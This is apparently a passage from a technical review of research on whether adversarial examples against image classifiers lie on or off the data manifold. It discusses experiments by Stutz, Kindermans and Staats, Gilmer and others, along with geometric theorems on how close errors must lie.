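The small angles are informative at codimensions 1 and 10 but not at 500, where random noise would produce even smaller ones. The result at codimension 1 is also harder to interpret, because the only perpendicular direction is along the radius, and moving one way along it leads to the other circle.

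### Straight lines, tilted boundaries and dimples

Three well-known accounts try to explain why a class boundary lies so close to ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed it to linear behaviour. If an attacker can change each of n inputs by at most ε, the best attack on a linear model changes each input by ε in the direction that raises the output. The output then rises by

ε · m · n

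where m is now the average size of a weight. In the earlier example with 3,072 inputs, m is about 0.0144, so a change of 8 brightness levels out of 255 moves the output by about 1.4. The formula explains how tiny changes add up, but it contains nothing about the data. It applies equally to an attack that leaves the manifold and to one that stays on it, so it cannot decide between the two explanations.

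In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) object that if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions, the ordinary output w · x also grows in proportion to n, so the attack has no greater relative effect in high dimensions. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took changes of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about the same change per pixel.

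Their objection holds for weights that follow the visible pattern of the digits, as these did, but not for leftover weights, which add nothing to the output on the data yet respond fully to an attack. This may be why Haldar and colleagues got a different result with deeper networks. They trained classifiers on photographs of dogs and churches at widths of 64, 128 and 320 pixels. Their estimates of the data's dimension hardly changed with image size, but the networks trained on larger images were easier to fool at the same limit on the change per pixel.

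Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise, so the only way to cross its boundary was to turn the right half grey, which a person would also find ambiguous. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* also points out that attacks made of many small steps work better than a single straight step, whereas the extra steps would gain nothing if networks were truly linear near an image.

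Tanay and Griffin propose instead that the boundary tilts until it lies close to the data. Suppose two classes are centred at −1 and +1 on a horizontal axis and vary vertically with a standard deviation of only 0.01. A vertical boundary is 1 unit from each centre. If we tilt it by 88 degrees, it is only 0.035 units from each centre but still misclassifies only about one point in 4,000. The tilt hardly affects ordinary accuracy because the data barely vary vertically. In their experiments with linear classifiers, strong regularization (a penalty on large weights) kept the boundary close to the one that separates the class averages, and weak regularization let it tilt to fit the training data. This account is well supported for linear models. It is less clear that regularization would be enough for networks, because weight decay helped little in the simulation by Haldar and colleagues.

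Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, argue that training normally places a network's decision boundary close to the data. In their example, the data lie on a flat sheet inside a box, with patches of red and blue points arranged like a chessboard. The trained network's boundary lay almost flat along the sheet, dipping slightly below the red patches and rising slightly above the blue ones, rather than forming the vertical walls between patches that we might expect. They propose that training first pulls the boundary towards the data and then forms these shallow dimples. Shallow dimples are enough because the network's output changes steeply perpendicular to the sheet, but this also means that a short step in that direction changes the label.

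The model explains why adversarial changes look like noise, since they do not point towards real images of the other class. It also suggests that adversarial training works by deepening the dimples. The evidence is most direct in two and three dimensions, where Shamir and colleagues could draw the boundary. For a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated. That agrees with the model, but the distance was already small before training, and a tilting boundary would also move closer to the images.

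The accounts disagree most about what training contributes. If leftover weights are responsible, the steep slopes off the data exist before training. On the tilting and dimpling accounts, training produces them, either by overfitting or as an easy way to fit the labels. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples often transfer, meaning they fool networks other than the one they were made for. This is evidence against leftover weights as the whole cause, because two networks with independent random starting weights have almost perpendicular leftovers. A step of length 1 that moves one network's output by 1 should therefore typically move the other's by about 0.018. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main open problem for their own model. Haldar and colleagues' theory explains transfer better, because the off-manifold direction in their theorem depends only on the data and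 labels, so different networks trained on the same clusters would share it.

### How widely a class spreads through image space

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a 2026 paper by Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli, starts from a network's classes instead of the data. For each class, it considers the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9, which it calls the class's perceptual manifold. If this set extends through nearly all of image space, any picture will be close to an image in it.

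To sample the set, Salvatore and colleagues start with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust it to raise the probability of the chosen class, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They stop when the probability passes 0.9. They then measure how many dimensions the samples occupy in two ways. The participation ratio is

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where each λⱼ is the variance of the samples along one principal direction. It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and D if it is equal in all D directions. The second measure infers the dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours. It underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous, so the paper treats its high values as lower bounds.

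For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. The nearest-neighbour measure was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard network and about 20 for natural images. Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network confidently assigns to a class exponentially many images that people would not put in it.

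A set defined by a probability above 0.9 always has the full 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense, because a small enough change to any member leaves it in the set. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread out, and the samples begin as noise, which already spreads evenly in every direction. If a small change to the noise is enough to make the network confident, the result will still look like noise and have a ratio near 3,072. The measurement is therefore strong evidence that confident errors lie close to almost any noise image, but weaker evidence about how much of image space they fill. The comparison is also uneven, because a collection of natural photographs leaves out many pictures that people would recognize, such as a cat with added static.

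Salvatore and colleagues repeated the test with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They searched for images with a similarity of 0.6, although natural images typically score only about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat". At CIFAR-10's resolution, the participation ratio was about 2,650 for both "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a truck", compared with 10 and 11 for natural images. At full resolution it was over 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, and a string of random letters gave much the same figure as a real description. All the samples looked like noise. They scored about twice as high as typical real images, so this is a clear case of a learned score that reaches its highest values far from the data.

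The paper compares dimension and robustness across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them adversarially trained. Networks that resisted attacks better had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and random images lay farther from those manifolds. The most robust networks still had participation ratios of about 250, but samples from a few of their lowest-dimensional classes began to resemble real objects. One network that kept 71% accuracy under attack produced recognizable deer, dogs and horses from classes with ratios between 80 and 140. A network with 43% accuracy under attack had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, and its samples were unrecognizable.

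The correlation does not show that high dimension causes the weakness, because robustness could itself lower the measured dimension. An image must change more before a robust network becomes confident in a new class, so the samples move farther from their starting noise and may come to vary in fewer directions. The distances and dimensions also come from the same samples, so they are not independent tests.

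In the paper's simplified geometric model, each class is an ellipsoid placed at random in image space. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, the expected squared distance from a random image to it falls from about 500 to about 50. This supports the link between dimension and distance, but it doesn't explain how small real attacks are. A standard attack, which changes each pixel value by at most 8/255, has a squared length of only about 3.

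The theory applies to examples both on and off the data manifold, because its argument is about distance. If a class's confident region passes close to every point in image space, the point in that region nearest to a given image could lie on or off the manifold. The theory does not predict how common on-manifold errors are. The samples that Salvatore and colleagues used to measure dimension all began as random noise, so they provide little evidence about errors among natural images.

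## Measuring whether adversarial images leave the data

Researchers have mainly used two measurements to test whether adversarial images leave the data. They either attack a classifier without restriction and then work out where the altered image lies, or restrict the attack to the data manifold and count how often it still succeeds.

An unrestricted attack tends to return the nearest or easiest error. Even if that error lies off the manifold, there may be errors on the manifold a little farther away. An attack confined to the manifold searches for those errors directly.

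### Where unrestricted attacks end up

Stutz and colleagues made both measurements on FONTS, their dataset of synthetic letters. The program that draws the letters has six continuous settings, so the images of a given letter and font form a surface of at most six dimensions in the 784-dimensional space of pixel values. They trained small convolutional networks on these images and attacked 1,000 test images. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 and stopped once the network's label changed.

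When they searched for the closest image to each altered image x̃ that the program could draw, they almost always got the original back. If π(x̃) is that closest image, then

‖x̃ − π(x̃)‖ ≈ ‖x̃ − x‖

so the distance to the manifold was about the full length of the change. If much of the change had pointed along the manifold, a slightly shifted or rotated letter would have been closer than the original. The attack therefore left the manifold almost at a right angle. Stutz and colleagues got the same result on EMNIST with their cruder nearest-neighbour method.

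Random noise would also leave a six-dimensional surface at about 85 degrees, so the right angle does little to distinguish adversarial changes from noise. The measurement is good evidence that these adversarial images lie off the manifold, but it does not show that the network gets them wrong for that reason.

Stutz and colleagues also explain why a gradient-based attack should leave in this direction. Suppose that training has made the loss L (the penalty for a wrong answer) constant along the manifold near x. Then for any direction v along the manifold,

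∇L(x) · v = 0

If the classifier does equally well on all the nearby data, the gradient has no component along the manifold, so an attack that follows the gradient starts at a right angle to the manifold. This argument predicts the easiest way to attack a well-trained classifier, but it does not rule out errors farther along the manifold.

### Likelihoods and fooling images

For natural photographs, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used a learned density. They trained PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, on CIFAR-10. They then compared the likelihood of each new image with the likelihoods of the N training images. If T training images were no more likely than the new image, its p-value was

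p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

The p-values of ordinary test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. Adversarial images had much lower likelihoods, even though the attacks changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels.

Random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood, but a ResNet classifier still got 87% of the noisy images right, compared with 92% without noise and 0% under the strongest attack. Low likelihood is therefore not enough to cause errors. The test also worked best on attacks that made larger changes, which suggests that its result depends more on the size of the change than on how much the change harms accuracy.

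Song and colleagues then tried to move the altered images back towards the data. Their method goes through an image pixel by pixel and replaces each value with the most likely one within 16 levels of the original. This raised the ResNet's accuracy under the strongest attack from 0% to 46%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. With adversarial training and a threshold chosen using knowledge of the possible attacks, accuracy under attack reached 70%.

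PixelDefend may have improved accuracy by returning the images to the data, or only by overwriting the attacker's changes. The same experiments help to separate these possibilities because they also tested feature squeezing, a simpler defence that reduces the number of colours and smooths the image without any model of the data. Both defences restored accuracy to 78% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest effective change. Against an attack made of many gradient steps, accuracy was 0% with feature squeezing and 46% with PixelDefend. Disrupting the pixels was therefore enough against the first attack, but the model of the data helped against the second.

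The clearest off-manifold errors involve images that nobody would mistake for data. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the images that a network scores highest for each class. On a digit classifier, images that looked like television static reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over its 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although static for 45 classes reached at least 99%. Images made of regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

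Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier divides the whole input space among its classes, so the region it assigns to a class can be much larger than the part that contains training examples. Many of the patterns that scored highest still contained features of the class, such as the orange of a starfish against blue water. The network had probably learned these features from real photographs and then responded to them in images that looked nothing like photographs.

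"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" also tests retraining the networks with the fooling images as an extra class. For ImageNet, the median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. For MNIST, new images still reached 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. The ImageNet result fits the off-manifold explanation, because adding training examples to a previously empty region removed many of the errors there. The MNIST result shows that covering some of the empty space can still leave plenty where the next search can find fooling images.

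Fooling images differ from ordinary adversarial examples because they have no original image or true label to preserve. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* partly links the two by comparing, for a range of networks, how far noise images and natural images of other classes lie from the region that the network confidently labels "truck". The two distances were strongly correlated across networks, and the natural images were slightly closer. Networks that confidently mislabel noise after a small change therefore tend to do the same with photographs. The distances do not show whether the resulting images lie on the data manifold.

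### Confining the attack to the manifold

Researchers usually assume that a small enough change to an image's pixels doesn't change its true label. They can't assume the same about a small change to a generator's settings, because moving along the manifold can turn one kind of object into another. For example, a handwritten 5 can gradually become a 6, and a classifier that then labels it "6" is correct.

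Stutz and colleagues therefore define an on-manifold adversarial example for an image x with label y as an altered version x̃ such that

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′

Here f is the classifier and p is the true data distribution. The classifier has made a clear mistake only if the original label is still the most probable one.

Nobody knows p for real images. Stutz and colleagues approximated the condition by treating every image from their generator for 5s as a 5, and likewise for the other classes. Kindermans and Staats object that this assumes the classes do not overlap, although some 1s and 7s in MNIST are indistinguishable. FONTS could have a similar problem because it allows rotations of up to a quarter turn, and an H on its side looks much like an I with serifs. Some of the apparent successes may therefore be images whose label is ambiguous.

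To confine the attack, Stutz and colleagues changed the latent code z, the short list of numbers from which a generator produces an image. For FONTS these numbers are the program's six settings, and for the learned generators there are ten of them. The attack looks for a change ζ that solves

maximize ℓ(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with every |ζᵢ| ≤ 0.3

where dec is the generator and ℓ is the classifier's loss. Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold examples this way on all their datasets, but with much more difficulty than ordinary adversarial examples. The changes were also easier to interpret. One removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover.

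They then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images to compare both kinds of attack with ordinary test error. With more training data, test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack both fell, but the success rate of the unrestricted attack hardly changed. The link between test error and on-manifold success was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, where the generators' images were less like real test errors.

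More training data from the same distribution reduced the networks' errors along the manifold but did little about their errors off it. This is the study's most informative result because it separates the two kinds of error in the same networks. Unrestricted attacks succeeded at a rate near the maximum, which could have hidden some improvement, so Stutz and colleagues also measured the average size of the successful changes on CelebA, a set of face photographs. They reached the same conclusion.

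They describe on-manifold robustness as essentially generalization, meaning good performance on new data. The two are closely related but not identical, because test error measures how often the model misclassifies a random image, while the attack measures how often a misclassified image lies within reach of a correctly classified one.

Stutz and colleagues also tried adversarial training along the manifold. For each training image, they searched for the nearby latent code whose image the network classified worst, and trained on that image. This substantially lowered test error on FONTS, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and smaller still on Fashion-MNIST. It recovered when they replaced the learned generators with adversarially chosen shifts, rotations and similar transformations, so imperfect generators probably caused the smaller gains.

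On FONTS, by contrast, ordinary adversarial training needed about 1.5 to 2 times as much data as normal training to reach the same accuracy. Stutz and colleagues argue that this is because the network has to learn noise-like patterns off the manifold as well as the letters.

### Recomputing the true label

Kindermans and Staats avoided the uncertainty about labels by using Squiggles, a synthetic dataset of curves. The classifier's task is to determine whether a curve crosses itself. A program converts a latent code into 100 points, draws the curve as a 60 × 60 image and checks whether it crosses itself. The program can therefore recompute the true label after any change to the code.

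They trained a ResNet-34 network on 66 million images and attacked it in latent space and in pixel space.

| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 98.75% |
| Ordinary | Most effective latent attack | 94.8% |
| Ordinary | Pixel attack of length 0.15 | 12.86% |
| With pixel noise | Pixel attack of length 0.15 | 92.84% |

The latent attack raised the error rate from 1.25% to 5.2%, while the pixel attack raised it to 87%. Kindermans and Staats tried nine limits on the latent change, from 0.01875 to 4.8, and 0.075 was the most effective, so an overly small limit does not explain the difference. Larger changes flipped the true label more often and could make the curve easier to classify.

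The latent search may still have missed some errors. It pushed the network's prediction away from the original label whether or not the true label changed, so part of the search went toward changes that do not count as errors. A search that also kept the true label fixed might have found more.

Kindermans and Staats also asked whether the network's mistakes were understandable. They measured the difficulty of a curve by the smallest latent change they could find that flipped its true label. Only 6% of ordinary curves were within 0.01875 of a flip, compared with 53% of the curves that the network misclassified without any attack. Errors from the latent attack were also closer to a flip than ordinary curves, though not as close as the errors made without an attack. The pixel attack worked on both easy and difficult curves.

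In the experiment in the last row, they added Gaussian noise to the training images to widen the manifold to include the attacked images. After this training, 92% of the previously successful pixel attacks failed, so they calculated that leaving the manifold could explain that share. This is substantial evidence for the off-manifold explanation in Squiggles, but it depends on what counts as inside the widened distribution. The noise had a length of about 4.8 on nearly every image, while the attack's length was only 0.15. The attacked images therefore had high density under the widened distribution, but training would almost never have produced images so close to the clean ones.

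Noise training can also make a network less sensitive to small changes in general, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of covering a particular region. Kindermans and Staats split the remaining attacks on this network into on-manifold and off-manifold components and found that most of the effect came from the off-manifold component.

The experiments were repeated with 120 × 120 images, which have four times as many pixels. Without noise training, the best latent attack lowered accuracy only from 99.59% to 98.62%, while the network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. This fits the theory that a higher codimension gives an attacker more directions in which to leave the manifold.

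### A study with the opposite headline

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) report in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* that approximately on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones, against both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They approximated the manifold in two ways. The first was to attack in the latent space of a generative model that takes the class label as an input. The table gives the networks' accuracy under this attack and under an ordinary pixel attack.

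| Dataset | Training | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Against pixel attacks | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Against pixel attacks | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet | Against pixel attacks | 38.88% | 7.23% |

For networks with ordinary training, the latent attack was stronger than the pixel attack only on CIFAR-10, and only by about two percentage points. It was much stronger against the adversarially trained networks, but those had trained only on pixel attacks. Training against latent attacks had the reverse effect. On MNIST, the resulting network kept 96.78% accuracy under the latent attack but only 2.11% under the pixel attack. These results show that a defence against one kind of attack can give almost no protection against the other, but not that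 on-manifold errors are generally easier to find.

The second approximation used principal directions, along which the training images of a class vary most or least. Xiao and colleagues allowed changes along only some of these directions and kept the same limit on the total length of the change. On CIFAR-10, a network with ordinary training kept 12% accuracy when the attack used the 500 directions of greatest variation, and 22% when it used the 500 directions of least variation. Without the restriction on directions, the attack reduced accuracy to 5.27%. For an adversarially trained network, they report accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% with 1,000 directions, but don't make clear which figure belongs to which set.

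The comparison shows that directions with more variation can be more useful to an attacker, but calling those directions "on-manifold" is harder to justify. Haldar and colleagues estimated that CIFAR-10 has about 9 to 32 dimensions, so most movements within a 500-dimensional subspace would leave a manifold of that size. For example, a faint, smooth pattern added to a photograph could stay within the subspace without producing a natural photograph.

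The theory that Xiao and colleagues develop is also closer to the findings of Stutz and colleagues than their headline suggests. They model the data as Gaussian clusters, with a loss that contains terms of the form

(distance from the centre along direction i)² / (variance along direction i)

As the data's variance along a direction approaches zero, the increase in loss from a fixed-length step in that direction grows without limit. Unrestricted attacks therefore concentrate on directions in which the data hardly vary. Adversarial training against these attacks concentrates on the same directions and leaves errors along the others.

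### Why the results seem to conflict

These studies define the manifold differently. In Squiggles and FONTS, it is the set of images that a known program can draw. In the other experiments, it is the set of images that a learned generator can produce, a flat patch through neighbouring images, or a subspace of principal directions. An image can belong to one of these approximations and still lie outside the real data.

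Counts of on-manifold errors that rely on a learned generator can be too high or too low. A latent attack may favour the generator's unrealistic outputs, which inflates the count. The generator can also omit genuine but rare images, such as letters in an unusual style, and an attack that uses it cannot find errors among them. One useful control is to encode and regenerate each image without an attack. If the classifier already gets many regenerated images wrong, some of the attack's apparent success comes from the generator.

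Attack budgets are another source of disagreement. On MNIST, Xiao and colleagues allowed changes of up to 1 in latent space and 0.3 in pixel space, but these numbers have different units. A small rotation of a letter can change many pixels by a large amount, and they acknowledge that their latent attacks can move an image far from the original. If both attacks have the same pixel limit, the unrestricted attack can reach every image that the confined attack can, so the confined attack can do better against the same network only if the unrestricted search failed to find the best available change.

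How a study checks labels can also change its result. Of these studies, only Squiggles recomputed the label after each attack. If Kindermans and Staats had counted every change in the network's answer as an error, large latent attacks would have looked much more successful than they were.

The amount of training data matters too. When Kindermans and Staats trained the same network on about 33,000 images instead of 66 million, its accuracy on the data before any attack was only 89.35%, which meant more than eight times as many errors. The low success rate of their latent attack was measured on a network trained with nearly unlimited, accurately labelled data, so we should not expect the same rate against a typical photograph classifier.

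The findings are largely compatible once we allow for these differences. In datasets where researchers can check, small unrestricted pixel changes usually move images off the data manifold. Models also make errors on the manifold, and these become less common as test error falls. Adversarial training against pixel changes does not reliably remove these errors.

### Newer models of the manifold

Mahler, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent*, approximate the manifold without a neural generator. They use diffusion maps, which are different from the diffusion models that generate images, to derive smooth coordinates for each class from distances between neighbouring training images. They then project new points onto the resulting surface. They report images that stay on this surface and still fool a classifier.

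Diffusion models can produce more realistic images than the generators in the 2018 experiments, but using one does not automatically show where an attacked image lies. Some defences add noise to an attacked image and use a diffusion model to remove it. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) measures how far the denoised images lie from the originals. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the final distance was roughly four or five times the maximum length of the attack, and the largest change to any pixel was 10 or 26 times the attack's limit. The process therefore did not simply undo the attack. It may have produced a different natural-looking image, so a classifier's recovery after denoising is weak evidence about whether the attacked image had left the manifold.

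*NatADiff* (2025) creates adversarial images by steering a diffusion model towards the intersection of two classes. In two-dimensional maps of a ResNet-50's internal features, the images from 12 pairs of classes clustered between the true class and the target class. This resembles the Squiggles finding that on-manifold errors tend to lie near the true boundary. However, the maps use features from the classifier under attack, so they don't independently measure where the images lie. The true labels also need care, because an image between two classes may not clearly belong to either.

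*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) describes an attack that suppresses the off-manifold part of a change while keeping the original limit on its size. Sharing that limit with an unrestricted attack would make the two easier to compare than if one were limited in pixel space and the other in latent space. The comparison would still depend on how well the method approximates the manifold.

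### The record of detectors and defences

Attackers have often found ways around detectors and defences that assume adversarial images lie off the data manifold. These failures show that learned estimates of the manifold are unreliable under attack, but they do not show that adversarial images lie on the true manifold.

Song and colleagues spent about ten hours attacking the complete PixelDefend defence with 100 images and failed to fool it. They found that the gradients became too small to guide the attack, so the failure was weak evidence that no successful attack existed. Kindermans and Staats report that later work defeated defences of this kind, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning an accurate manifold.

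Detecting adversarial images would not settle whether they leave the data. Razmjoo and colleagues report detecting more than 92% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 by measuring the dimension of the network's parameter gradients. Those gradients may distinguish attacked images from ordinary ones whether or not the attacked images have left the data manifold.

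## Calculating how near errors on the data must lie

Attacks confined to the data manifold find errors on letters, digits and curves, though less easily than unrestricted attacks. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues designed a dataset on which such errors lie close to almost every correctly classified input. They also proved that any classifier with even a small error rate on this dataset must have errors near correctly classified inputs. This is the strongest case for the on-manifold explanation, but how far it applies to photographs depends on whether they resemble the dataset.

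### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

The data are points on two concentric spheres in n dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Each point is equally likely to come from either sphere and to fall anywhere on it. The classifier predicts which sphere a point came from. The true label depends only on the point's distance from the centre, so nobody has to judge whether an altered point has kept its label. The data manifold is also known exactly.

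The attack moves a point in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, then rescales it to its original length to keep it on the manifold. It repeats this up to 1,000 times and stops at the first error. Every point it reaches lies on the same sphere as the starting point and has the same true label.

In the first experiment, n was 500 and the classifier was a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. The attack still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

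Gilmer and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices of the input space to see where the errors were. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary was close to the ideal circle midway between the spheres. In a slice along two directions found by the attack, the network misclassified the entire outer circle. A two-dimensional slice takes up almost none of a 500-dimensional sphere, so random samples missed these errors.

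The density is the same everywhere on each sphere, so these errors are not in low-density regions. They are also inside the support and at zero distance from the manifold. They are rare only in that the whole set of them has a tiny probability. An optimizer can therefore stay within the data in every other sense and still find inputs that random sampling almost never returns.

The number of dimensions, n, matters a great deal. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training with n below 100, the attack eventually stopped finding errors, although undetected errors may have remained. At n = 100, the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7.

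The nearest point where the network gives a different answer may be off the sphere rather than an error on it. If the decision boundary is midway between the spheres, a step of 0.15 straight outwards from the inner sphere changes the answer of even a perfect classifier. But points between the spheres have no true label, so that change is not clearly an error.

### Reading the errors from a simpler network

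Gilmer and colleagues also trained a "quadratic network", whose errors can be worked out from its coefficients. It rotates the input x into new coordinates z, computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + αₙzₙ² − 1

and answers "outer sphere" if the result is positive. On the inner sphere the squares zᵢ² add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the coefficients αᵢ. If no coefficient exceeds 1, the average can't exceed 1 either, and the network makes no errors there. On the outer sphere the squares add up to 1.69, so the network makes no errors if every coefficient is at least 1/1.69, or about 0.59. The network is therefore perfect exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1.

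A random point has its length spread fairly evenly over the 500 coordinates, so the weighted average is close to the plain average of the coefficients. If the plain average is about 0.8, the network is right on nearly every random point, even when many individual coefficients are out of range. But if one coefficient is 1.2, the point on the inner sphere along that axis gets a result of 0.2 and the wrong label. An optimizer can find such errors by shifting a point's length onto the coordinates with the largest coefficients.

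The quadratic network learned a perfect solution when it received new samples throughout training. When it was trained on only 1 million points, it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere, but most of its coefficients were out of range. The paper's main text reports 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, while a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. The two may describe different training runs. At either error rate, random testing would be very unlikely to find a mistake.

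In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started the network with all its coefficients in the correct range. Further training lowered the average loss but pushed many coefficients out of range, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. The average loss can fall when the network becomes more confident on typical points, even if it gets worse on very rare ones.

Gilmer and colleagues calculate that in 2,000 dimensions, a classifier that uses only 38% of the coordinates can have an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴, which is too low for any feasible random test to detect.

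### Why rare errors must lie close by

Let E be the set of points on the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and let its measure μ be the share of the sphere it covers. Gilmer and colleagues asked how large the average distance d(E) from a random point to the nearest error can be.

The average distance to the nearest error depends on the shape of E. If the errors are scattered, most points will have one nearby. The average distance is largest when all the errors form a single round cap, like the region around a pole, because a cap has the shortest boundary for its size and so the fewest points just outside it. This is an isoperimetric inequality, related to the fact that a circle encloses a given area with the shortest boundary. Gilmer and colleagues took the version for spheres from a 1977 paper by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman. With this result, the average distance to a cap is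 an upper bound for every error set of the same size, so it is the only distance we need to calculate.

Suppose the cap contains every point whose first coordinate x₁ is greater than some height h. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so x₁² averages 1/n and x₁ has a standard deviation of 1/√n. When n is large, x₁ is approximately normally distributed. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, the cap's share of the sphere is

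μ ≈ 1 − Φ(h√n)

which gives h ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. A typical point has x₁ close to 0, and its shortest route to the cap raises x₁ to h. The average distance is therefore about h, and for any error set of measure μ

d(E) ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

The proof sketch in the paper has an extra factor of √2, but distances to simulated caps matched the formula without it. For n = 500, √n is about 22.4, and the formula gives these limits:

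| Share of the sphere misclassified | Greatest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | About 0.4 |

Reducing the error rate moves the errors away very slowly. To double the limit from 0.10 to 0.21, a developer would have to make the errors about 6,000 times rarer.

In three dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of a sphere extends only 11.5 degrees from the pole. In 500 dimensions, a 1% cap reaches to within about 6 degrees of the equator, because nearly all of the surface is close to the equator. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in some high-dimensional distributions, almost every point lies close to any set that isn't extremely small.

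The network's errors in the first experiment were closer to the data than its accuracy required. They were at a distance of 0.18, but the theorem allows an average distance of up to 0.23 at an error rate of 1 in 10 million, and more at lower error rates. The theorem therefore does not fully explain how close the errors were.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes, and compared error rates with distances to the nearest error at several stages of training. The distances were always close to the theoretical limit for the network's error rate, even for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. Only a lower error rate could therefore move the errors much farther away. The comparison excluded the most accurate networks because their error rates were too small to measure with a million samples.

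The same geometry makes it hard to detect attacks on this dataset. Most misclassified points are also close to correctly classified ones, whether an attacker found them or they came up by chance. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples have no special feature that a detector could use.

### Inevitability for perfect classifiers

The theorem for spheres applies only to classifiers that make some errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a similar result that also covers perfect classifiers. They count any nearby input that the classifier labels differently as an adversarial example, whether or not the new label is wrong.

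One of their theorems treats images as points in a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1. It applies to any class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or within a distance ε of a different label, with a probability of at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the highest density the class reaches, and it equals 1 if the class fills the cube evenly. The published theorem has −2πε² in the exponent, but *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* points out that the proof gives −πε².

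For a class with U = 1, the formula implies that at least 99.3% of images are within a distance of 1 of a different label, in any number of dimensions. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, the cube has a diagonal of about 55, so a change of length 1 is small.

The proof starts with the part of the cube that the classifier assigns to other classes, which makes up at least half the volume. An isoperimetric inequality for cubes implies that nearly every point lies within a short distance of this part. Only the few remaining points are safe, and their total volume is tiny, so a class can put much probability there only if its density is very high.

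This theorem supports the on-manifold explanation less strongly than the spheres theorem does, because it shows only that a boundary is close. The nearby input with a different label may be correctly labelled, or it may lie in a region that contains no data, so it need not be an error on the data.

The guarantee also disappears when classes occupy little of the cube. If a class fits inside a box half as wide as the cube in each of 3,072 dimensions, the box has only 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the cube's volume, so U is at least 2³⁰⁷². The formula then gives no guarantee unless ε is at least about 26, which is almost the distance between an all-black CIFAR-10 image and one with every pixel at mid-grey.

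If the data lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to every image so that the data fill some volume. The theorem would then apply to the noisy images, but their density could still be too high for the result to be useful.

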